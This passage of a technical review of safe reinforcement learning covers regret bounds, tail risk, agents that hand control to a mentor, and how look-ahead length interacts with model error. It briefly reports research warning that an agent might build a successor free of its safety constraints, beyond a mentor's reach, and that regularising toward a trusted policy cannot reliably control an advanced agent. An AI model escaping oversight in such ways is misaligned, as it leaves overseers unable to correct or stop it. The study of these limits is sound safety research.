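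The horizon affects regret bounds much as it affects sample bounds. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DOPE+ and gives the leading term of its regret bound as N^2.5 · S√(AM)/d. If the margin d grows in proportion to the episode length N, this term becomes N^1.5 · S√(AM), which has the same power of N as the lower bound for unconstrained learning. If the margin stays fixed, the term grows as N^2.5.

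*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero-violation learning to linear function approximation, where the agent uses a set of features to generalize between states. The number of times its algorithm must run the known safe policy grows only logarithmically.

### Rare catastrophes

In all these results, "zero violation" refers to expected cost. Suppose one robot causes a scrape with a cost of 1 in every episode, and another causes no scrapes but has a 1-in-1,000 chance per episode of a wreck with a cost of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so a budget of 1 permits both. Over 1,000 episodes, however, the second robot has a 63% chance of at least one wreck.

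Strong regret doesn't prevent this either. A delivery robot that takes the fast route in every fourth episode has a large strong violation, but one that takes it with probability 1/4 in each episode has none, even though both take it equally often on average. The mixing rule relies on the same kind of averaging, since the uncertain policy may be far over budget when the agent runs it.

An engineer could count only wrecks, at a cost of 1 each, and set the budget to the highest acceptable probability of a wreck. Costs can't be negative, so the slack can't exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.001 and episodes of 100 steps, the extra factor N²/ζ² in the strict bound is at least 10 billion. Some problems need less data than this worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a learner can meet a very small budget with a reasonable amount of data. With a budget of zero there is no slack, and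 the strict bound no longer applies.

Another reply is to limit the cost of each step. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), low costs at one step cannot make up for high costs at another, so the agent cannot save up its budget for one very harmful step. The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from its starting state. It may still violate the limits while learning, although the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But the limit applies to the average cost of a step, so a step with a small enough chance of a wreck is still allowed.

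A tail-risk constraint accounts for rare, severe harm by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. For the robot that always causes a scrape, this average is 1. For the other robot, a tenth of the worst 1% of episodes are wrecks, so the average is 100. A limit of 10 would permit the first robot and rule out the second.

The agent has to know how likely the rare, severe harms are before it can obey the limit. The second robot has about a 90% chance of getting through its first hundred episodes without a wreck, and until it has one, its record would look better than that of the robot with the scrapes. It can learn the risk from its own experience only by having wrecks. If the harm can't be repaired, the agent has to learn the risk from another source, such as a reliable simulator or a mentor.

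## The view that the agent must ask for help

A person who knows a robot's surroundings can often keep it safe, even if they can't list every danger in advance. Some researchers therefore let the agent hand control to a mentor when the agent lacks the experience to act safely. The mentor must not make irreparable mistakes, but doesn't have to be good at the task.

### Why an optimal learner tries everything

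One of the main arguments for this view is a theorem about asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. This requirement is weaker than no-regret, since even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it.

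Even this modest goal requires the agent to try everything. Suppose an agent keeps passing a red button, presses it five times and then never presses it again. There is a possible world that is identical to the agent's own until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent would see the same things in both worlds, so it would never press the button a sixth time in the second world either. It would miss the permanent maximum reward there, and so fail to meet the goal of being optimal in every world. The same argument applies to any number of presses, and to any sequence of actions that a program can specify in any recurring situation that a program can recognize.

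The proof assumes that the agent's actual world does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent already receiving them would have nothing to gain from the button. Cohen and colleagues note that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

If one of these action sequences has a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts will eventually destroy it unless the opportunity disappears. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because a person or an autopilot in that position would have lost much of its ability to act.

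The theorem doesn't limit when destruction happens, so it might come long after any practical run has ended. The theorem also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. The earlier views avoid its conclusion by assuming more about the world, for example that it is smooth or that a fallback is safe.

Another option is to give up on optimality. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that weighs the reward it could lose by exploring against the likely gain. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent believes a second action has a 50% chance of never giving a reward and a 50% chance of giving 1 at every step from some unknown step onward. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward per step from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward,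 and another attempt would lower the expected reward to 0.455 or less. The agent therefore stops exploring, which may be sensible but leaves it with no guarantee of finding good behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues instead leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's policy by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it cannot keep learning at the same rate forever. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of handing over control tends to zero and that its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's from the same position.

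They tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where about a fifth of the squares contained traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. But the proof gives no rate at which Mentee becomes independent, and only its exploration is safe. Mentee could still make a fatal mistake while following a plan it wrongly believes is good.

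### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a regret bound for an agent that gets help in a world with traps. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes it difficult to give to the agent. An agent that can delegate single actions to a mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") can learn from what the mentor does.

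The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state. First, it never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, which rules out entering a trap. Second, it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor can meet both conditions and still do badly. If every action is safe, a mentor that acts at random meets them, and an agent that always delegated to it would do just as badly.

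The agent starts with K hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed interval before picking again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates to the mentor and updates its beliefs after seeing what the mentor does.

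In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent might have two hypotheses: that action 1 leads to heaven and the mentor always takes it, or that the same is true of action 2. Neither action passes the check, so the agent delegates. Once the mentor takes action 1, the agent can discard the second hypothesis.

The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, one far-fetched hypothesis under which an action is fatal could make it delegate forever. The agent may drop the true hypothesis, but the probability of this is at most about Kη.

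Kosoy proves that, for γ close enough to 1, the agent's regret in total discounted reward is at most

C · [K⁶ · ln K · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1/(1−γ))^(3/4),

where A is the number of actions and C is a constant. The quantity τ measures how much reward a repairable mistake can cost. It is closely related to the mixing time, which is how long the world takes to settle into its usual pattern under the best policy, regardless of where it started. If τ + 1 is sixteen times as large, the bound doubles. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples it.

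The largest possible regret is 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. The bound grows more slowly than the horizon, so the fraction of reward lost tends to zero as the horizon grows, but reducing this fraction to a tenth of its value takes a horizon 10,000 times as long. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 9, and ignoring the constant, the bound is below the largest possible regret only for effective horizons above 300 million steps. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the effective horizon. Unlike most agents with a mentor, this one is guaranteed to come close to the best policy even if its mentor does not.

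The result covers traps, as long as the mentor knows how to avoid them. Kosoy (2017) had published an earlier version on the AI Alignment Forum, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. In a comment there, Michael Cohen argued that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can reach every state from every other, which would rule out traps. The comment refers to a step in the proof that discards all states the agent cannot reach from its starting state. This step keeps both heaven and hell, because the agent can reach either one from the start, even though it can leave neither.

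Kosoy acknowledges that this condition makes the 2017 result unsuitable for agents meant to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe alone. A later extension relaxes the condition for worlds where a catastrophe is impending. It divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In corrupt states, neither the reward nor the mentor is reliable. The mentor must meet the original conditions only in safe states. In dangerous states, it may make a serious mistake with a small probability δ per step, which is also roughly the rate at which the catastrophe strikes.

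Suppose that only a secret code of n binary digits can prevent a disaster. The mentor types at random and recognizes the right code only once it is on the screen. The mentor alone would need about 2ⁿ steps to find it, and the disaster would almost certainly happen first. The agent can type the code that each of its hypotheses suggests and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it. If δ falls as n^(−5) as the codes get longer, the agent's probability of disaster falls roughly as n^(−1/4), while the mentor's approaches 1. For this, the agent needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true code.

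### Asking in unfamiliar states

A self-driving car never sees the same scene twice, so a finite list of states or hypotheses describes its situation poorly. An agent in an infinite state space has to decide when a mentor's earlier answer applies to a new state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action for state s′ in state s, instead of the mentor's action for s, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a fixed constant times the distance between the two states.

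This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of states into many short sections, each with its own right action, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections of equal length on a line of length 1, c is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

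To rule out such cases, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by a number d. One version of d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible assignment of two actions. If d is finite and the states are not too concentrated in a few places, the total excess risk over the run and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero as T grows. Another version of d applies when an adversary can choose the states.

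The 2024 paper considers only the risk of catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that it can. It defines regret as the mentor's expected reward over T steps minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same starting state. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

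The first reduction begins with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then learns the right answer. For a simple class of policies, it makes about d log T mistakes in T steps. The new version asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps, k out of T on average, and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k. For example, if the original algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes in 100,000 steps, the new one can run for a million steps, ask on a tenth of them and make at most about 200 mistakes.

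The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent keeps a record of unfamiliar states and the mentor's actions in them. When it proposes an action, it looks for the nearest recorded state where the mentor took that action. If the distance is greater than a threshold r, the agent asks for help, follows the mentor and adds the new state to its record. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. By local generalization, a wrong action then adds a risk of at most cr, so the total excess risk is at most cr times the number of mistakes.

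The third reduction shows that an algorithm with low risk also earns high reward, without any change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the agent's states. If the total excess risk is at most R for every assignment of risks that satisfies local generalization, the first loss is at most TR and the second at most R. An irreparable mistake can reduce total reward by up to T, so R must tend to zero for regret to grow more slowly than T.

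With n-dimensional states, r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. In one dimension and a million steps, the threshold is 0.001 and the agent asks about 32,000 random questions. It makes about 32 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.03. Multiplying by T gives a regret of about 32,000, or 3% of the run. The table shows this percentage for other cases, and it applies equally to questions and to regret per step.

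| Dimensions n | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

With ten dimensions, the percentage does not fall to 1% until T reaches 10⁴⁴, because the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The exponent is the same as in an older bound for infinite spaces where every error is repairable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

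### Imagined losses that make novelty unattractive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that needs no separate measure of distance between states. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −Z, for some large Z. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal.

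The agent considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. At each step, it normally takes the action with the highest expected value, measured as a discounted average of future rewards. If the highest value is −1 or less, a mentor acts for that step. The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from what its mentors do.

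Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem uses a measure of novelty called the stopping probability. This is the chance that a randomly chosen program, reading the history of everything the agent has done and observed, halts at exactly the present moment. It is high when a short rule picks out this moment, such as "stop the first time the robot enters a lift". They prove that there is a constant C for which a mentor always acts when the stopping probability is at least C/(Z + 1). When the agent acts for itself, it never chooses an action that would raise the stopping probability to this level.

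Asymptotically optimal agents press the red button because it might lead to heaven, and this proof nearly reverses that argument, with the agent leaving the button alone because it might lead to hell. For any such rule, the agent has to consider a world that is identical to its own until the rule applies, after which every reward is −Z forever. Past experience can't exclude this world. If the agent gives such worlds a total probability of 2% and Z is 100, its expected value is at most 1 − 101 × 0.02 = −1.02, so a mentor takes over.

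It follows that the agent will never cause an event that b bits of program code can recognize before a mentor has caused it, provided that Z is at least 2^(b+C′) for another constant C′. If b + C′ is 30, Z must be at least about a billion, and each further bit doubles that minimum.

The second theorem concerns performance. At each step, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent's expected value with that of its best mentor, starting from the same position, and call a positive difference a shortfall (in a slightly simplified description). They prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps is at most

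T^(2/3) · [ln T/(4(1−γ)) + 4(Z+2)² · ln(1/w)/p² + 6(Z+1)²]

plus terms that grow no faster than T^(1/3). Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world, and p is the smallest probability with which it picks any of the mentors in the comparison when it hands over at random. The number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed size therefore grows hardly faster than T^(2/3), and the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time.

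The bound grows with the square of Z, so protecting against more complex events weakens the learning guarantee. With a single mentor, Z = 100 and a true world that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is uninformative until the run exceeds 10¹⁹ steps, because the sum of squared shortfalls can never be larger than T.

The comparison also starts from wherever the agent is, so it does not count the loss from having ended up in hell. Only the safety theorem protects the agent from getting there.

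### How a longer horizon delays independence

To find out whether a mentor's approach pays off, the Golden Handcuffs agent has to watch for long enough to see the rewards that matter. In the theorem, each random handover at step t lasts

ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps

and begins with probability t^(−1/3) at any step when no handover is under way. The length is proportional to the effective horizon, while the probability does not depend on it. At γ = 0.99 and t = 10⁶, a handover lasts 230 steps, and the agent acts for itself for only about 99 steps between handovers. The mentor therefore acts about 70% of the time. The table shows the mentor's share for other cases, counting only random handovers.

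| γ | Effective horizon | t = 10⁶ | t = 10⁹ | t = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 96% | 78% | 32% |

Once handovers are rare, an agent with ten times the effective horizon must run more than a thousand times as long to become equally independent. At ten decisions per second, a million steps take 28 hours, a billion take about three years, and 10¹² take more than 3,000 years. An agent that plans for the distant future may therefore become independent eventually in theory, but still need constant supervision for as long as anyone uses it.

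The logarithm in the formula adds to the delay. At t = 10⁶, rewards after a handover still carry about 10% of the total discount weight. The handovers have to keep getting longer for this error to disappear. At t = 10¹², they last 460 steps and the weight has fallen to 1%.

Safety handovers come on top of this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety handovers is at most Z · ln(1/w)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, Z = 100 and a 100-bit world, this bound is about 690,000. Because the bound is finite, the fraction of steps spent on safety handovers tends to zero over a long run, but the bound grows in proportion to both the imagined loss Z and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ).

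These schedules are sufficient for the proof, but a practical agent might need to ask for help less often. Mentee handed over control far less often in its small grid, also at γ = 0.99. Kosoy's agent needs relatively few delegations because it asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what is safe. This requires a finite list of hypotheses.

### Where help can fail

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. An agent that is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as its mentor may still not be safe enough. A mentor with a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per step has only a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps without one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no almost perfectly safe mentor is available.

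A single possible mistake by the mentor matters even more in Kosoy's method, because the agent checks only whether the mentor might take an action, not how often. If the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a fatal action, that action can pass the check, and the agent may take it every time. Kosoy's conditions exclude such a mentor, but human mentors make mistakes. Golden Handcuffs tolerates mentor mistakes better. If Z is 100 times the value needed to prevent an event, the agent can cause that event only after the mentors have caused it at least nine times.

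Ebtekar and Cohen point out that mentors also have to cope with the consequences of what other policies have done. A careful driver who would never have entered a bend at high speed may not know how to get through it safely when the car hands over control halfway. The mathematical models also assume that help arrives within the same step, which a human could not manage at ten decisions per second.

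A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better solution if the mentor can recognize every danger, because it interferes less with the agent. But they argue that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize the danger if the agent proposed one. When the agent asks the mentor to act, the mentor only needs to know something safe to do.

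Replacing the mentor with a model trained to predict the mentor's actions would save human time, but it brings its own risks. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) shows that the common practice of keeping an agent's behaviour close to such a model can't reliably control an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy's actions.

Recognising unfamiliar states is another weak point. The method by Plaut and colleagues needs exact distances between states, in a description of the world where similar states carry similar risks. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across. If the risk of cancer rises abruptly at 3 millimetres, a description that records only size makes the two cases look alike even though their risks differ. An agent that relies on this description will not ask for help when it should, and the limit on the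 harm from each mistake no longer holds. The agent doesn't need to know the right description, only how far the current state is from earlier ones, but Plaut and colleagues say that even this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

Golden Handcuffs avoids the need for such a detector by considering all computable worlds, but no computer can do the calculation exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, since some research suggests that networks also favour simple explanations. They have not tested this, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether an agent can be both safe and useful enough for real tasks. The method by Plaut and colleagues is computable, but the version they describe in full must first build a large collection of policies that approximates every policy the mentor might have, which takes a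 lot of computation.

Even a perfect version of Golden Handcuffs would refuse many harmless actions, because it treats good and bad novelty alike. A delivery robot might not use a new bridge until a mentor had crossed it. If no mentor can achieve some simply described goal, such as finding a cure that is beyond any human, a large enough Z also prevents the agent from achieving it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

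## Whether planning further ahead enlarges or shrinks the safe set

If failure soon follows every irrecoverable state, as the H* assumption requires, a short look-ahead detects every such state and a longer one adds nothing. If every plan must end in a known safe state, a longer look-ahead lets the agent go further, because the controllable sets grow with the horizon H. Both arguments work best when predictions are accurate. If the agent must learn its model, its predictions become less certain with every simulated step, so a longer look-ahead can also shrink the set of states it may visit.

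### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is 10 units from a wall. At speed v it moves v units per step, and it can slow by 1 unit of speed per step. A car at speed 4 covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units before it stops. Stopping from speed v takes v steps and v(v+1)/2 units of distance. The planner permits a speed if it finds a plan of at most H steps that stops the car at or before the wall.

Now suppose the model is slightly wrong, and the car's true position after k steps may differ from the prediction by up to 0.4(1.5^k − 1) units. Each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds 0.2. The planner has to leave this much extra room:

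| Speed | Steps to stop | Road needed | Error when stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 | 6.95 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.63 | 11.63 |

The effect of the error depends on whether the planner may end a plan as soon as the car has stopped or must predict all H steps. The next table gives the highest permitted speed in each case.

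| Look-ahead H | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error counted until the car stops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Error counted for all H steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Error after H steps | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 2.64 | 4.16 | 6.43 | 9.85 |

With an exact model, looking further ahead never reduces the permitted speed, because a planner allowed eight steps can still choose a three-step plan. The permitted speed stops rising at 4 because a car at speed 5 needs 15 units of road to stop, which is more than is available.

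If the planner counts the error only until the car stops, the limit falls from 4 to 3. Speed 4 uses all ten units of road, so even a tiny error rules it out. Looking further ahead doesn't lower the limit again, because the car's position becomes no more uncertain once it has stopped.

If the planner counts the error for all H steps, the permitted speed rises and then falls as H grows. At H = 6, speed 3 would require 6 + 4.16 = 10.16 units, so the limit drops to 2. At H = 8, even speed 1 would require 10.85 units, so the planner permits only a car that is already stopped. The car and the road are the same as before, so the planner rules out safe speeds only because it predicts further than it needs to.

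A similar effect made exploration too cautious at H = 5 in the pendulum test by Koller and colleagues. Letting plans end early avoids the problem only if the agent can stay where the plan ends. A drone hovering in gusty wind keeps drifting, so its error may continue to grow.

The effect is also separate from the risk that accumulates before an agent is recalled. That risk comes from the agent acting for longer, whereas here the car does the same thing at H = 3 and H = 8.

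### Why a poor model favours short plans

Planning less far ahead saves computing time, and with a learned model it can also lead to better decisions. Petrik and Scherrer showed this for models that simplify the world. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, later showed it for models that are inaccurate because the agent has little data.

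They compare long-range planning with overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small data set. In their analysis, the agent plans with a discount factor γ that may be lower than γ_eval, the one used to score it. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if there are no ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies become candidates, meaning they would be optimal under some transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them are usually candidates. A bad policy can more easily look best by chance when there are more candidates.

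Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward the agent loses by planning with its learned model. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon for planning. If γ_eval is 0.99 and the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, its loss is with 95% probability at most

(100 − h) + 2h² · √(ln(40·S·A·P) / (2n)),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of candidate policies and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first part is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which falls as h grows. The second part comes from errors in the model and rises with h².

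For ten states, two actions and P at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is lowest when h is about 0.1√n. The best effective horizon is then 10 steps for n = 10,000 and 19 steps for n = 40,000, so four times as much data nearly doubles it. But the bound is very loose, since its lowest value at n = 10,000 is 95 and no policy can lose more than 100.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. For each MDP, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, ranging from 5 to 50 random walks of ten steps. As γ increased, the loss typically fell and then rose. The best γ averaged less than 0.65 at all four sizes, which means an effective horizon of less than three steps, even though the agent was scored over roughly a hundred. In almost all the MDPs, the best γ rose with the amount of data.

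They found the same pattern when the model was exact but the agent could not search it thoroughly. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, they limited the planner to 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. The planner always earned the most reward at a medium planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

Engineers can choose γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and checking the resulting policy against a model built from the rest. In the random MDPs, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each data size. The check can favour short-sighted policies when the held-out part is small, because a model built from few observations makes the world look less random than it is.

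These results concern reward and come from worlds where mistakes do little lasting damage. In the random MDPs, every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so an agent rarely stays in a bad position for long. An effective horizon of three steps would be too short to detect the danger at the crossroads that Brorholt and colleagues tested, which became visible only at a look-ahead of 100. In the bound, such a danger is part of the first term, the loss from neglecting what happens later.

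Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the analysis to agents that can't observe the full state of the world. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which the optimal policy no longer changes. Planning with a higher γ gains nothing and makes the agent more sensitive to errors in its model. For γ below this value, they split their bound on the loss into a bias from looking less far ahead and a variance from the learned model. Both shrink if actions have little influence on the next state, or if all states are about equally valuable.

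One experiment used 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each, merged into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. The agent could not distinguish states within the same group. With fewer groups, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and the agent lost less by planning with a short horizon. With a single group, the best discount factor γ was 0.

That last result follows from merging the states. If the agent sees only one group, every action appears to lead to the same place, so only immediate rewards matter. The merged model also treats the hidden states in a group as equally likely. An action that gradually moves the agent towards a hidden trap would look harmless in this model, and the short horizon would be optimal only within it.

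Lefebvre and Durand also tested the idea on CartPole, a task where failure limits the reward. An agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 500 steps. They trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, 150 in total, and ran each from 100 new starting positions. Without noise, the highest discount factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better than 0.98. With strong noise, no agent learned the task. The agents learned directly from experience, without a model to simulate, so the result is about the effective horizon and supports the argument about look-ahead only indirectly.

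### Experiments that change only the look-ahead

Several experiments from 2026 use one safety method with different look-aheads. Their results differ mainly because the methods get their safety from different sources.

When safety depends on the plan itself, planning further ahead usually helps if the predictions are good. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that ordinary model predictive control became safer as its planning horizon grew. Two other methods in the same test used a safety value function, which estimates whether the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Their safety did not depend on the horizon, because the function covers what happens after the last simulated step.

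*Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) found a similar benefit for a robot moving among obstacles. With a maximum look-ahead of 1.8 seconds, the controller could not always find a workable plan. At 2.2 seconds it was more reliable, but one arrangement of obstacles remained difficult. At 3.8 seconds it succeeded in all ten runs for every combination of obstacles and replanning rules except one, where it succeeded in nine.

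Longer plans can make an agent less useful without making it less safe. In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026), a robot had to assemble parts without pressing harder than 5 newtons. The controller corrected actions to respect this limit, whatever the length of the plan. The robot never exceeded the limit in the 640 episodes for each task and look-ahead, but longer plans often reduced its success rate:

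| Task | H = 3 | H = 8 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 98.1% | 94.7% | 79.7% |
| Meshing gears | 94.8% | 96.2% | 69.7% |
| Threading a nut | 89.2% | 70.2% | 50.6% |

The researchers trained the model for three-step plans and did not retrain it for the longer ones, so some of the decline may come from this mismatch rather than from the length of the plans.

Training with a longer horizon can reduce the damage. *VIGOR* (2026) trained agents with look-aheads of 3, 5 and 10 on two simulated tasks, spinning an object with a finger and opening a door. It reports that agents with longer look-aheads learned more slowly, because prediction errors accumulated, but reached similar final rewards. The paper did not measure safety.

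A longer look-ahead reduced safety in an experiment by Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their agent learns from recordings that contain no accidents, such as recordings of a robot whose operator always stepped in before a collision. Some recorded states were therefore safe only because the operator intervened. To find them, the method starts from recorded states, simulates H steps with a learned model and notes which simulations end in a violation. A language model writes the rule for what counts as a violation, based on a description of the task.

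The table gives the average cost, and a cost of 1 or less counts as safe. The figure for each of the two kinds of task is the average of the published results for the tasks of that kind.

| Tasks | H = 2 | H = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 navigation tasks | 1.20 | 6.18 |
| 5 speed-limit tasks | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| All 17 | 0.87 | 4.41 |

Planning three steps further ahead made the navigation agents about five times as unsafe but hardly affected the others. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the learned model, which was fairly accurate for the speed-limit tasks and much less so for navigation. The navigation agents also earned more reward at H = 5, so they may have taken more risks. But with the setting used for the main results, they earned almost as much at an average cost of only 0.60.

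Xue and colleagues rely on the H* assumption and use their theory to explain why a distant danger is harder to detect. In their bound, the allowance for model error is proportional to γ^t · t, where t is the number of steps before the violation. They therefore tell the language model to write a stricter rule that also counts states close to a violation as unsafe, as the drone's 30% battery limit does. Without the stricter rule, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51.

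Safe long plans are also harder to find. Many planners draw random sequences of actions and discard the unsafe ones. If each action had an independent 80% chance of being safe, about 11% of ten-step sequences would be safe, but only 0.1% of thirty-step sequences. The planner in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) instead starts from a sampled plan and gradually improves it, with a safety constraint at every step. In simulated navigation, it earned significantly more reward than two sampling planners at look-aheads of 20 and 30. In the main comparison, it also had fewer violations even though the others drew 128 times as many samples, but the difference in violations was not statistically significant. Some of the harm observed with long look-aheads may therefore come from weak search, which a better planner could fix without better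 data.

The best look-ahead can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans further ahead where they accumulate slowly. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. This rule is a weakness for safety because it shortens the look-ahead in unfamiliar states, where the agent may most need early warning.

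### How data and the safe region grow together

So far, the model's error has been constant, but an exploring agent collects data that reduces it. The smaller error allows the agent to go to new places, where it collects more data. In the car example, halving the error raises the highest permitted speed from 2 to 3 at H = 6 and H = 7, and from 0 to 2 at H = 8, even if the planner counts the error for all H steps.

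Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this process ends. Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume a calibrated model, whose set of possible next states always includes the true one. The "feasible zone" contains the actions the agent may take in each state. An action belongs to it if the current state is safe and every possible next state has an action in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone therefore remains safe forever, not just for a fixed number of steps.

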